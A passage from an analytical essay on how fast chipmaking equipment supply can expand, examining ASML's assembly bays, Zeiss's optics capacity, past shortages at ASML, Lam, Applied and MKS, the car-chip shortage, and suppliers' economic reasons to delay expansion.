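The minimum build time can also fall. If ASML reaches its target, it will have cut the cleanroom stage by between 27% and 32% without changing the physics of the machine. That would mean at least that much of the old cleanroom time was due to ASML's methods. Dassen said that ASML could drop some tests and still maintain quality, which the company will have to show in its customers' fabs. Mirror-making may also get faster, since more accurate polishing would mean fewer rounds of correction, though manufacturers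 can't safely skip the measurements.

A bay that holds each machine for 22 weeks can turn out about 2.4 machines a year. ASML expects to ship around 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July results call. At 22 weeks each, that would take about 28 bays with no idle time. If all 28 were full, another machine would have to wait even if all its parts were ready. Waits grow quickly when orders exceed what the bays can handle. ASML does not expect to need new cleanrooms for the 30% increase it plans for 2027, so bays may not be its tightest limit at present.

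That makes parts the more likely constraint. The wait for parts is also the hardest portion of the lead time to see from outside, because it includes queues at hundreds of other companies, each with its own fixed steps, missing parts and occupied workspace.

### Why one late part stops a machine

One late part can hold up a lithography machine worth about €240 million, because the machine can't print wafers until it is complete. Engineers can sometimes assemble other modules while they wait, but they can't align the optics with a mirror missing or test the machine without its laser.

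The odds are worse than most people would guess. Suppose a machine needs 100 parts from separate suppliers, and each part has a 99% chance of arriving on time, whatever happens to the others. The chance that all 100 arrive on time is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So the full set is on time for only 37% of machines. If each supplier is on time only 95% of the time, that share drops to about 0.6%. For the full set to be on time for 90% of machines, each supplier would need to be on time about 99.9% of the time.

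The length of the delay grows in a similar way, because the machine has to wait for whichever part comes last. Suppose reliability is 95% and late parts are four weeks late on average, with short delays more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). The average delay across all deliveries is then only 1.4 days, but the last of the 100 parts is almost nine weeks late on average. A purchasing department could truthfully report that suppliers were doing well while nearly every machine was late, by an average of about two months.

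If the machine sits half-built in a bay for those nine weeks, it also delays the next one. The bay is occupied for 31 weeks instead of 22, which cuts the bay's yearly output by 29%. A toolmaker can avoid tying up the bay by starting work only when it has every part, but the customer still waits just as long for that machine.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate of ASML's performance. An EUV machine has far more than 100 parts. If each of the 15,000 parts in a standard illumination system had a one-in-10,000 chance of being late, all the parts would arrive on time for only 22% of systems. Zeiss evidently does better, since it could hardly keep a schedule if four out of every five systems were missing a part. The simple model leaves out stocks of parts and delays that affect many parts at once, both of which are important.

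A stock of parts lets the factory keep working until a late delivery arrives. In the example with 95% reliability, four weeks' stock of every part would raise the share of machines with a full set from 0.6% to about 16%, and eight weeks' stock would raise it to about 51%. Cheap parts such as screws and cables are easy to stock for much longer, so they should rarely hold up a machine. Optics are far more expensive to stock. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Carl Zeiss SMT and its subsidiaries in 2025, so eight weeks' worth would tie up almost €700 million. ASML also warns that overestimating demand can leave it with excess stock that becomes obsolete.

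Stocks of parts work much better against scattered delays than against a lasting shortage. If a supplier can provide only 80% of what the toolmaker uses, an eight-week stock can hide the shortage for 40 weeks. Once the stock runs out, the toolmaker can build only as many machines as it receives parts for.

For a given level of reliability, assuming that each part is delayed independently is too pessimistic if delays tend to affect many parts at once. Suppose the 100 parts come from ten suppliers, and each supplier delivers its ten parts either all on time or all late. With the same 95% reliability, the full set is on time for about 60% of machines, compared with 0.6% when each part is independent, because the late parts are concentrated in fewer machines.

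But shared causes can also lower every supplier's reliability at once. ASML lists strikes, fires, energy shortages, pandemics and cyberattacks as possible causes of disruption, and some of its suppliers have already had cyberattacks and shortages of raw materials. A boom in orders has a similar effect, because parts makers all receive more orders in the same months and may compete for the same materials and staff. If a boom lowered every supplier's reliability from 99% to 95%, the share of machines with a full set of parts would fall from 37% to 0.6%, even if suppliers failed independently. The boom would also drain everyone's stocks at the same time.

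ASML has only one supplier for many parts, although a second would help. The company describes its usual approach as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that one firm makes the part while another has the skills to make it. ASML says EUV parts are often so complex that a second source would be uneconomic. The forty-month wait for one Japanese laser part shows how much a single supplier can delay delivery.

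### Zeiss and the limit on ASML's output

Zeiss is ASML's most important sole supplier. In the risk section of its annual report for 2025, ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output and that Zeiss is its only source of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement. ASML warns that it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped making optics for a long period.

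Companies write risk sections to warn investors, so they tend to describe the worst case. This one also doesn't state Zeiss's capacity or how often Zeiss has reached its limit. ASML's financial ties to Zeiss are better evidence of how seriously it takes the problem. ASML bought a minority stake in Zeiss's semiconductor division in 2016. At the end of 2025 it had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to the division and had paid €1.19 billion in advance for optics, according to Tom's Hardware. Together these sums equal about 70% of what ASML bought from Zeiss that year. The loans for investment carry no interest, and Zeiss has seven or fifteen years to repay them. A shortage of cash is therefore unlikely to be holding Zeiss back.

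Zeiss builds the optical columns at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany. In May 2022, it broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. In July 2026, a little over four years later, staff moved into the first new building that the company has announced as ready. Zeiss (2026) describes this building as offices, so it does not show how long a new optics factory takes to build. The company will open the other buildings in stages and has given no date for the last one. Parts of the expansion will clearly take longer than four years, though Zeiss may have chosen to spread the work out.

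Optics factories are unusually hard to build. Zeiss describes six major projects running at once at Oberkochen, next to working production lines. The buildings must be solid enough to keep vibrations away from the optics, and earthworks or demolition can disturb measuring instruments nearby. Zeiss must therefore plan construction around production, and building faster could reduce the existing factory's output. In Jena, builders had to cast each of two floor plates in one piece to control vibration, pouring 14,600 cubic metres of concrete over ten days. The Jena building will house Zeiss's work on masks and microscopes, so it adds no mirror capacity, but it gives an idea of the standards involved.

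Zeiss's new factory at Wetzlar will also help EUV production less than its size suggests. Zeiss says it will have more than 12,000 square metres of production space and about 150 employees, but an earlier Zeiss announcement listed DUV systems among its products. Construction was planned to start in spring 2023 and was still under way in July 2026. The factory could matter a good deal for immersion DUV machines, which ASML also wants to produce 30% faster in 2027.

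Hiring and training staff may take as long as constructing buildings. Carl Zeiss SMT's workforce tripled over seven years, according to Zeiss, or about 17% a year. ASML's planned increase of 30% in a single year is much faster. Output can grow faster than staff if each person produces more, but new staff need time to learn such specialised work, and experienced colleagues have to spend time teaching them.

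Zeiss has nevertheless supplied much more without waiting for its four-year expansion to finish. ASML recorded sales of 44 low-NA EUV machines in 2025 and expected to ship about 65 in 2026, an increase of nearly half. Some of the optics may have come from stock, but Zeiss must also have found ways to make more in the space it had. The division's revenue rose 23% to €5.06 billion in the year to September 2025.

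Zeiss rejects the idea that it will hold ASML back. Frank Rohmund, who heads its semiconductor division, told Bloomberg he was confident of meeting the high demand. Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (3 August 2026) adds that the company can expand further if necessary. Reporting on the same interview, van Gerven recalled that Zeiss had already been a bottleneck twice. The first time was in the 2010s, when EUV became ready for mass production and chipmakers ordered more machines than Zeiss could equip, and the second was during the pandemic boom.

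Fouquet's warning of a shortfall in 2027 and 2028 came ten weeks after that report. Ingham presents it as a statement about ASML's own supply and does not name Zeiss as the cause. Fouquet and Rohmund could both be right. ASML's plan for 2027 implies about 85 low-NA machines. If Zeiss can deliver optics for all 85, it has met ASML's demand, even if chipmakers wanted 100 machines. Orders had also kept growing since the summer, so Rohmund may have been referring to a smaller total.

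ASML's plan supports Rohmund's assurance, because the company would be unlikely to promise investors 30% more machines without an understanding with Zeiss, its only supplier of optics. However, neither account of the interview gives the number of optical systems Zeiss can make in a year, or how long it would need to increase that number. His assurance is reasonable evidence that Zeiss can support growth of about 30% a year for a year or two, but very weak evidence that it could support a much larger and more sudden increase.

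## Suppliers that fell short although delivery would have paid

A supplier that delivers late usually loses money, and its customers often lose much more. Yet several times since 2010, suppliers have delivered late despite high rewards for prompt delivery. Why they were late matters for predicting how a sudden expansion would go, because money can persuade a reluctant supplier to expand but helps much less if the supplier is already trying and failing.

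### The EUV light source

ASML and its partners spent years promising chipmakers an EUV machine fast enough for mass production. The machine's speed depended on the power of its light source, because the resist on a wafer needs a certain amount of light. A source with a tenth of the planned power takes about ten times as long to expose the wafer. Around 2010, the makers of light sources promised 100 watts or more, but for several years they delivered only a small fraction of that.

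Because of the delay, chipmakers printed their finest layers in several passes on immersion machines, which took more steps and more equipment. ASML had to wait for income from a product that no other company could sell.

In 2012, three of ASML's largest customers paid to speed up its development work. ASML (2012) announced in August that Intel would buy 15% of the company, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%, for a total of €3.85 billion. The three also promised €1.38 billion for research and development over five years. They gained little control, because the shares carried votes only in exceptional circumstances.

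Only the research contribution, about 26% of this €5.23 billion, was new money for engineering. When ASML (2012) issued shares to Intel and Samsung, it said it would return the proceeds to its other shareholders. But the shares gave the three chipmakers a stake in ASML's success, which may have made them more patient.

When TSMC joined, ASML (2012) said the research money was for EUV technology "beyond this current generation" and machines for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. ASML expected both in the second half of the decade.

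In October, ASML (2012) reported that the light source still limited the productivity of EUV machines, and announced an agreement to buy Cymer, the company developing it. ASML completed the purchase in 2013. The source reached about 250 watts in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, six or seven years after the customers' investment.

Nobody knows how long it would have taken without their money. Volume production did begin in the second half of the decade. But if ASML meant high-NA machines by "the next generation", the first of those shipped only in December 2023. ASML never delivered the 450-millimetre machines, because chipmakers lost interest in the larger wafers and it stopped the work.

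The development of EUV is good evidence that money cannot guarantee when a technical problem will be solved. ASML stood to gain a monopoly and its customers paid part of the cost, but the engineers still needed years to make a brighter plasma. The delay provides little evidence about how fast ASML can build more of a machine that already works, because the toolmaker already knows how to make the light source. It would be relevant to a large expansion only if the expansion depended on something new, such as a much faster way of polishing mirrors.

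### ASML's shortage of DUV machines in 2022

The shortage of 2021 and 2022 is a closer parallel, because toolmakers were trying to make more of products they already sold. On an April 2022 investor call, ASML (2022) put demand for DUV machines at about 600 that year, and Wennink, then its chief executive, said the company could probably ship only 60% of that. *ASML* (Shilov, 2022) reported his remark under a headline about orders for chipmaking tools in general, but the text applies it only to DUV machines. ASML kept its target of about 55 EUV machines for the year.

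Even for DUV, the 60% looks optimistic. It would have meant shipping 360 machines, or 90 a quarter, when ASML was shipping about 60 a quarter. Shilov reports that ASML planned to ship around 240 machines that year, which is 40% of the 600 demanded. Wennink did expect shipments to rise during the year, but he also said elsewhere in the call that 60% would make him "pretty happy". The figure fits 2023 better, when he hoped to ship more than 375 machines and again put demand at 600. In 2022, ASML probably met between 40% and 60% of DUV demand.

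Customers had a lot to gain from faster delivery. One large Chinese chipmaker told ASML that it had sold all its output until the end of 2023, including output from capacity it was still adding. According to SemiWiki's *Too much demand*, an analyst's commentary, buyers cared less about price than about getting a machine at all.

ASML responded with overtime, hiring and shorter production cycles. It also sold software that made machines already in fabs more productive, which Wennink called the quickest way to add wafer capacity. And it relied more on fast shipments, which leave the factory before final testing. Optics & Photonics News reports that with these, a machine could start contributing to a fab's output up to a month sooner.

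Fast shipments make ASML's sales figures a misleading guide to how late its machines were. In the first quarter of 2022, it shipped nine EUV machines but recorded revenue from only three. In July, ASML (2022) cut its growth forecast for the year from about 20% to about 10% because more fast shipments would delay around €2.8 billion of revenue until 2023, even though customers would already have the machines.

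The DUV shortage was real. Wennink said the usual lead time, counted from the purchase order, had become "completely irrelevant". Buyers now faced the capacity lead time, which is how long ASML and its suppliers needed before they could build more machines. He expected that to take at least another two years, after which the normal wait could return to nine months or less.

Most of the new capacity had to come from suppliers. ASML was asking them to support about 600 DUV and 90 low-NA EUV machines a year by 2025, up from about 375 and just over 70 in an earlier plan. Wennink said all of them had accepted the target, but they still had to find builders, get permits, hire people and order specialised machinery. He expected many to confirm 85% or 90% of what ASML had requested.

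### Machines without their last parts

Lam Research and Applied Materials had spare capacity in their own factories but could not get enough parts to use it.

Lam Research had expanded all its factories in 2021. In the first quarter of 2022 it had promised investors a recovery in output, but its revenue of $4.06 billion was below the middle of its forecast range. In the call transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2022 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2022), chief executive Tim Archer admitted that the expected timing of the recovery had "proved to be optimistic".

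Lam was shipping machines that still lacked critical parts so that customers could begin installing them, but it could not count the revenue until the parts followed. Its deferred revenue, money for goods or services it has not yet fully delivered, rose by more than $600 million in three months to over $2 billion. An analyst on the call estimated that about $1.5 billion of this was above Lam's normal level, and the finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said this was consistent with what he saw.

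An unfinished Lam machine was therefore much less useful to a fab than a machine from ASML's fast shipments, which was complete and needed only final tests. Shipping early still saved time, because installation could begin before the missing parts arrived.

Lam spent heavily to speed up deliveries. It sent its own experts to work at key suppliers, invested in their capacity, redesigned machines to accept other parts and added about 600 employees in a quarter. Its gross margin fell to 44.7%, which an analyst described as the lowest since 2015. Bettinger guessed that deferred revenue would grow a little more by June and hoped it would then start to fall. Instead, Lam Research (2022) reported that it rose from $2.2 billion in June to almost $2.8 billion in September, though the total doesn't show how much of that increase came from unfinished machines.

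Applied Materials had the same problem a few months earlier. In the quarter to October 2021, it missed at least $300 million of sales because it lacked parts, about 7% of its usual quarterly sales of chipmaking machines. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said that factory capacity was "not a limiting factor", according to Applied Materials' *應用材料 (AMAT) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2021).

The missing parts were largely chips. Applied's suppliers could not get enough logic, power and analog chips from chipmakers and distributors to finish the electronics that go into its machines. The finance chief, Bob Halliday, said suppliers used thousands of electronic components and Applied was closely watching about 100 of them. Only about ten caused the trouble at the end of the quarter, mainly in programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery.

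The shortage had become partly circular, since chipmakers needed machines to make more chips and Applied needed chips to finish the machines. In principle, everyone gains if chipmakers serve toolmakers first, because a machine contains very few chips compared with the number it will help to make. But the chips reached Applied through distributors and makers of subassemblies, so chipmakers probably found it hard to know which orders would end up in chipmaking equipment. Halliday said Applied was asking its own customers, the chipmakers, to release more chips.

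That effort partly worked. Applied resolved several of the worst component shortages in February and March 2022, but Covid shutdowns at a few suppliers then delayed about $150 million of revenue in April. It accepted extra costs to speed up deliveries and sometimes joined a machine's modules for the first time at the customer's site, according to Applied Materials' *AMAT Q2 2022 Earnings Call* (2022).

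Even so, total output barely changed. Applied had forecast revenue of $6.16 billion for the quarter to January 2022. It recorded $6.25 billion in the quarter to April and forecast the same amount for the quarter to July. Chipmaking machines accounted for $4.48 billion of that forecast, which Applied said was well below demand. Different parts ran short over those months, but the effect on deliveries was much the same.

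The dollar figures are a poor measure of how long each delay lasted. Applied ships many machines in the last weeks of a quarter, so a part that arrives two weeks late can move the sale of a whole machine into the next quarter. Most of the missing sales were probably delayed rather than lost. Applied Materials (2021) reported that its backlog for chipmaking machines rose from $5.5 billion to $6.7 billion in the quarter of the $300 million shortfall, which fits this reading because customers were evidently still waiting for their machines.

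### The cyberattack on MKS

MKS Instruments makes power supplies, gas controls and other equipment that toolmakers build into their machines. It discovered a ransomware attack on 3 February 2023 (The Record, 2023). Later that month, Applied Materials (2023) forecast revenue of about $6.40 billion for the quarter to April, after deducting $250 million for a cyberattack on a supplier. Applied did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg's *Applied Materials' Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* linked the deduction to the attack on MKS.

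Most of the expected $250 million loss never showed up in Applied's total revenue. Without the deduction for that loss, the midpoint of Applied's forecast would have been $6.65 billion, and in May, Applied Materials (2023) reported revenue of $6.63 billion. MKS may have recovered sooner than Applied expected, or Applied may have sold more of other products. It also helped that the attack came at the start of the quarter, which left almost three months to catch up.

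MKS's accounts suggest that it recovered quickly. MKS Instruments (2023) reported $440 million of revenue from the chip industry in the second quarter of 2023, up 42% from the quarter of the attack, so the earlier quarter brought in about $310 million. The $130 million gap overstates the damage, because the later quarter probably included deliveries delayed from the earlier one. Yet Applied, just one of many customers, had expected to lose $250 million of sales. A missing subassembly can hold up machines worth many times its price, although the delay here seems to have been short.

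### How far the industry fell short

These shortfalls happened while toolmakers were growing fast. Applied estimated that spending on fab equipment rose by about 40% in 2021, to around $85 billion, and said supply limited it. Both Applied and Lam thought chipmakers would have spent $100 billion or more in 2022 if they could have got the machines. By July, Lam Research (2022) had lowered its forecast for actual spending to the low to mid-$90 billion range because it expected shortages to restrict industry output for the rest of the year.

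On those figures, growth slowed from about 40% to about 10%, and the industry delivered at most 95% of what customers wanted. Shortfalls varied widely between kinds of machine. ASML, for example, could supply perhaps half of the DUV machines its customers asked for. A fab needs every kind of machine, so the scarcest kind mattered more to chipmakers than the average shortfall.

The estimates of unmet demand came from companies with an interest in making it look large, and some customers may have asked for more than they needed. Lam's Archer said he did not believe customers were overstating their needs, and that demand would have exceeded supply even if a few were.

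### The car-chip shortage

The best-known argument that bases a forecast on a shortage concerns cars. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate how soon AI could do nearly all human work at human cost or less. One step in their forecast is a huge expansion of chip production, which they give a 46% chance. They call the semiconductor industry's record in resolving shortages the "clearest proof" that such expansions take years.

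Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020 when the pandemic cut their sales. Demand recovered sooner than they expected, and they could not get enough chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that carmakers lost about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion of revenue in 2021 because of the shortage. The two figures come from separate secondary sources but are at least compatible, since they imply lost revenue of about $19,000 per vehicle.

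They call this money a "prize" for anyone who could make some extra chips. They also consider the case an easy test, because cars use only about 10% of the world's chips and mostly don't need the most advanced kinds. The industry still needed more than three years to meet the demand. They attribute the delay to the complexity of the machines and buildings, which take years to construct, test and ship.

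The weak point is that the $210 billion was the carmakers' revenue, and chips account for a small part of a car's price. Applied's Dickerson put the average value of the chips in a car at $600 in 2022. At that price, the chips for 11 million cars would have brought chipmakers $6.6 billion, about 3% of the carmakers' lost revenue. The missing chips were worth even less, because a carmaker that lacks one controller may have all the others in stock.

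Chipmakers could have charged much more during the shortage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the carmakers' lost profit in the tens of billions of dollars. A loss of $20 billion would be about $1,800 per car, so a carmaker would gladly have paid $100 for a chip that normally costs $5. Such high prices reward a chipmaker that can deliver now much more than one that has to order machines and open a new fab two or three years later, when the shortage may be over.

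New capacity was expensive compared with the likely sales. In late 2021, Applied was tracking 59 fab projects with potential equipment spending of about $300 billion, an average of roughly $5 billion each. That average includes some of the most advanced projects, so fabs for older chips would cost less. But even if chipmakers had kept half of the $6.6 billion as profit, they would have needed several good years to pay for a new fab, and longer at lower margins.

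The suppliers had reason to doubt that strong demand would come. The carmakers asking for more chips in 2021 had cancelled their orders the year before. Chipmakers had since moved capacity to consumer electronics and computers, which were selling well during the lockdowns, as Electronics360 reports. Investors also worried about a glut, which happened regularly in past cycles, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Applied Materials gives weak forecast as chip shortages persist*.

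The small size of the shortfall supports the same conclusion. Chip sales worldwide were roughly $500 billion a year, so $6.6 billion was a little over 1%. If chipmakers had been able to move that much output from other products to cars, they would not have needed new fabs. In practice, a fab can't switch freely between kinds of chip, carmakers have to approve the parts they use, and other customers had contracts and were also short of chips. The cars went unbuilt partly because of how the industry allocated its existing output, so the shortfall is weak evidence of how fast the industry can add capacity.

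Still, good evidence supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on the later part of the shortage. According to Wennink, almost every customer ASML had ever sold to was asking for DUV machines by April 2022. Demand was especially strong for the simpler "dry" models that print older kinds of chip. He had recently met an executive whose industrial company was buying washing machines to take out their chips. Applied said used equipment had become scarce too. Chipmakers had clearly decided to expand by then, and the lack of machines was holding them back.

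The three years therefore include both the time chipmakers needed to decide that the demand would last and the time they then spent waiting for equipment. If the decision took a year, for example, the physical expansion took about two. Three years is then an overestimate of the minimum time needed to add capacity, at least for a future boom in which customers commit their money at the start.

### Could not, would not, or cannot tell

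A supplier "could not" deliver if it had the money and the motive, tried, and failed. It "would not" deliver if it could have supplied more but judged that the extra capacity wouldn't pay. Several of these cases fit one description at first and the other later.

| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Could not | The technology did not yet work |
| Lam and Applied, 2021–2022 | Could not | Parts were missing while their factories had room |
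| MKS, 2023 | Could not, briefly | A cyberattack stopped a working supplier |
| DUV machines, 2022 | Could not that year; cannot tell for earlier years | Suppliers needed about two years to expand |
| Car chips, up to about early 2021 | Mostly would not | Carmakers had cancelled orders, and other customers were buying |
| Car chips, from late 2021 | Mostly could not | Chipmakers wanted machines they could not get |
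| Capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 | Cannot tell | Demand weakened before the deadline |

Whether a supplier could have delivered depends on the period considered. Applied could not have obtained a missing controller at any price in the last week of October 2021, but larger stocks bought a year earlier might have covered the shortage. Dickerson made this point when he described the industry moving from "just-in-time to a just-in-case approach", with more stock and more spare capacity. He argued that the sales a company could gain this way were worth far more than the savings from keeping both low. If he was right, toolmakers and their suppliers had chosen to hold too little stock for years.

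ASML's DUV shortage raises the same question about Zeiss. SemiWiki calls lens production perhaps the biggest constraint and says Zeiss did not want to grow as fast as demand would have allowed, "likely for fear of the cyclical nature of the industry". This is an analyst's guess about a private decision. It is plausible because optics factories are slow to build and hard to use for anything else, but Zeiss's slow growth would look much the same from outside if it had been expanding as fast as it could.

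The plan for 90 EUV machines is the hardest case to judge and may be the most relevant to a future expansion. ASML set the goal during the 2022 boom and warned that it might not become a final plan. Its plans for 2027 imply roughly 85 low-NA machines, still slightly fewer than the 90 it had wanted to be ready to make by 2025. Newer machines print more wafers an hour, so the shortfall in useful capacity is smaller than the machine count suggests.

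ASML and its suppliers may have reasonably slowed the expansion when orders weakened after 2022. Suppliers may also have failed to build what they had promised. ASML's sales figures don't show which explanation is right, because a company with few orders and plenty of capacity can sell the same number of machines as one with little capacity. Either way, the capacity ASML wanted in one boom was not ready when the next one began.

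## Why a supplier may choose not to expand

A supplier is unable to expand by a given date if it could not add capacity by then even with a guarantee that customers would pay for all of it. It is unwilling if it would add capacity only with such a guarantee. The same company can be both if it has no way to add capacity this year and does not want to pay for a plant that would open in three years.

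Outsiders can't run this test, but several signs help.

| Sign | Suggests the supplier is unable | Suggests the supplier is unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Idle assembly bays while customers wait | It lacks parts or trained staff | It has both but limits its output |
| A customer offers to pay for new capacity | It refuses, or accepts and finishes no sooner | It accepts and expands sooner |
| Rising prices | It is also investing as fast as it can | Its investment stays flat |
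| Investment plans | Projects are waiting for permits, builders or machinery | It has cash and suitable sites but no projects |

A supplier may refuse a prepayment because it can't build any faster or because it prefers to keep its product scarce, so a refusal alone doesn't reveal the reason. A prepayment also protects a supplier less than a guarantee does. If the supplier has to credit the money against later deliveries, it gets cash early but still owns an idle plant when orders stop.

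*ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML is preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years without new cleanrooms. It would then make about 110 low-NA EUV machines in 2028, which would require about 33 bays at its target of 15 to 16 weeks per machine. Its 2026 output required about 28 at the older, slower pace. Unless ASML can convert other space or speed up further, it probably had some spare bays in 2026 while customers were waiting. If so, parts, staff or earlier decisions about capacity limited output more than space did.

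### The value of waiting

A plant that makes mirrors or lasers takes years to earn back its cost, so building one is profitable only if demand outlasts the boom that prompted it. Chipmakers buy most machines to add capacity, so they need far fewer when their own sales merely stop growing. They can also postpone or cancel planned purchases. A supplier that builds at the first sign of a boom therefore risks having too few orders to keep the new plant busy.

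Forecasts don't remove this risk. In October 2025, ASML (2025) told investors only that it expected its 2026 sales "to not be below 2025". Nine months later it was forecasting €43 billion to €45 billion, 31% to 38% above the 2025 total. The earlier statement gave only a minimum, but it shows how little ASML was ready to promise shortly before the shortage. A parts maker further from the chipmakers has even less information about future demand.

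A sensible supplier might wait even when a plant is worth building. In an invented example, a plant costs €100 million, and its future profits are worth €180 million if demand lasts or €40 million if demand fades. Building at once therefore earns €80 million or loses €60 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain is €10 million.

Now suppose the supplier can wait a year, by which time it will know whether demand has lasted. If demand has faded, it does not build and loses no money. If demand has lasted, it builds, but it has missed some early sales, so the profits are worth only €160 million. The €60 million gain also comes a year later, so at 10% interest it is worth about €55 million today.

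| Choice | If demand lasts (€ million) | If demand fades (€ million) | Average (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +80 | −60 | +10 |
| Wait a year, then build only if demand has lasted | +55 | 0 | +27 |

Waiting is worth €17 million more than building at once, even though the plant was profitable on average from the start. Economists call this the option value of waiting, and it comes entirely from what the supplier learns during the year. If the supplier learned nothing and built anyway, the average gain would be zero, and building at once would be better.

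The example also shows which customer offers would change the supplier's mind. A promise to pay about €35 million only if demand fades would make building now as attractive as waiting. So would a bonus of €35 million for the early output if demand lasts. A permanently higher price has much less effect, because the supplier would collect nearly all of the increase even if it waited. Every €10 million that higher prices add to the plant's value in the good case raises the average gain from building now by €5 million and the gain from waiting by about €4.5 million. Higher prices would have to add €380 million to that value, almost four times the cost of the plant, to change the decision.

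Before committing to expand, suppliers can design the plant, apply for permits and prepare the site, which costs relatively little and shortens the delay if they later decide to build. Demand rarely becomes clear on a fixed date, so a cautious supplier may wait through much of a boom.

### How one toolmaker weighed early against late

A toolmaker faces a similar choice when deciding whether to start building a machine before the customer has placed a firm order. Cohen, Ho and colleagues studied this decision in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (2003), using confidential records from a major chipmaker and one of its largest equipment suppliers.

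The chipmaker shared "soft orders" through an online system. Each one specified a machine and a delivery date, but the chipmaker could change or withdraw it free of charge until it issued a firm purchase order. Chipmakers typically asked for delivery within three months of the firm order, but this supplier needed about four and a half months on average to make a machine. To deliver on time, it often had to start work before the order was firm.

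The researchers followed 143 soft orders over eighteen months from January 1999. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery dates of 76 of the remaining 100. A supplier that started building early could therefore be left with a half-built machine and no buyer, or finish a machine months before the customer was ready for it.

In the researchers' model, the supplier chooses the start date with the lowest expected cost:

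expected cost = *p* × *c* × (months of work before a cancellation) + (1 − *p*) × [*h* × (months early) + *g* × (months late)]

Here *p* is the chance of cancellation, and *c*, *h* and *g* are the monthly costs of working on an order that the customer later cancels, of holding a finished machine, and of being late. The researchers estimated these costs by finding the values that best explained when the machines were finished, assuming that the supplier had chosen its start dates sensibly. They estimated that if a month of lateness costs 1, a month of work on a cancelled order costs about 2.1 and a month of holding a finished machine costs about 3.

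The chipmaker's ranking was surely the reverse. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up by the same four researchers, cites an industry estimate that delays in installing a fab's capacity cost more than $100,000 an hour, or over $70 million a month. The machines in the follow-up cost about $1.4 million each on average, so financing one for an extra month at 12% a year would cost only $14,000. Not every late machine holds up a whole fab, but a chipmaker would clearly rather receive a machine a month early than a month late.

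The supplier ignored most of that difference because the cost fell on the chipmaker. The chipmaker bought each type of machine from a single company and couldn't quickly switch, and a supplier could always blame a late delivery on missing parts. The chipmaker paid nothing for cancelling, so the supplier bore the cost of cancelled orders.

Cohen and colleagues used the model to estimate the effect of better terms on the delay, which averaged a little under 0.4 months, or about eleven days. Doubling the supplier's cost of being late would have cut the delay by four or five days. Halving both the holding and cancellation costs would have had about the same effect, while halving the cancellation cost alone would have saved only one day. No single change would have eliminated the delay, because the other costs still gave the supplier a reason to delay.

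The estimates rely on inferred start dates because the supplier kept no record of when it started work. The researchers worked backward from finishing dates using an estimate of manufacturing time. If missing parts delayed some machines in ways this estimate didn't capture, the supplier would appear unwilling to start sooner when it was actually unable to finish sooner. The model's predictions explained about 40% of the variation in finishing dates. The ratios of two and three are therefore rough, though the chipmaker took the findings seriously enough to start giving suppliers a range of possible orders instead of a single number.

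Suppliers' caution sometimes turns out to be right. Cohen and colleagues recall that in 1997 Boeing struggled to build more 747s because its suppliers apparently didn't believe its forecasts. By mid-1998, after the Asian financial crisis, Boeing was planning to cut 747 production.

### How cancellations and late deliveries feed each other

A larger follow-up study covered 3,031 orders from one chipmaker to 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53% of the soft orders became firm. The study estimated what made a soft order more likely to become firm, and then what made a firm order arrive sooner or later. It accounted for the machine's price, whether the machine used new technology, the lead time the chipmaker had asked for and whether the industry was growing.

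Suppliers delivered later when the chipmaker's forecasts had proved unreliable. Each one-month shift in the chipmaker's delivery dates added roughly five to eight days to an order's lead time, depending on whether the shift affected that order or the chipmaker's other recent orders with the same supplier.

Cancellations did more harm, especially in a boom. The paper describes these results loosely, but on the reading that best fits its figures, when the industry's new orders exceeded its shipments, raising the share of recently cancelled orders from zero to 45% added about 72 days to delivery times. In a downturn, the same increase added less than a week. This makes sense because a supplier with plenty of work loses more by reserving capacity for an order that may be cancelled.

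The chipmaker was also more likely to cancel orders from suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues overstate this effect when they say a week of lateness raised the likelihood of cancellation by 19 percentage points. Their coefficient of 0.19 comes from a logit model, which measures changes in odds. At the sample's average cancellation rate of 47%, it implies an increase of about five points. The paper also defines past lateness in months but interprets it in weeks, so the unit is unclear.

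The researchers see these results as a cycle of retaliation. A chipmaker that expects late deliveries inflates its forecasts, and suppliers learn to discount those forecasts and start work later, which makes late deliveries more likely. Some of this pattern could also arise without retaliation. The study covered the end of the dot-com boom and the slump that followed, so suppliers may have been late because they were overloaded, and the chipmaker may have cancelled orders because its own sales were falling. The study controls for the business cycle, but only by separating periods of growth from periods of decline.

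ASML's customers have less freedom than this chipmaker had, because most make down payments and face penalties for cancelling. But their forecasts for later years commit them to much less, and a parts maker deciding whether to build a new plant relies mainly on those forecasts.

### ASML's plan for 90 EUV machines

In November 2022, ASML turned the goal it had put to its suppliers early that year into a plan, with a slightly later date. It said it would raise its yearly capacity to 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines in 2025–2026, and to 20 high-NA machines in 2027–2028 (ASML, 2022). The accompanying presentation, *Megatrends, wafer demand and capacity plans to support future growth* (Wennink, 2022), specified that the 90 were low-NA machines and that the figures were "capacity plans, not shipment plans".

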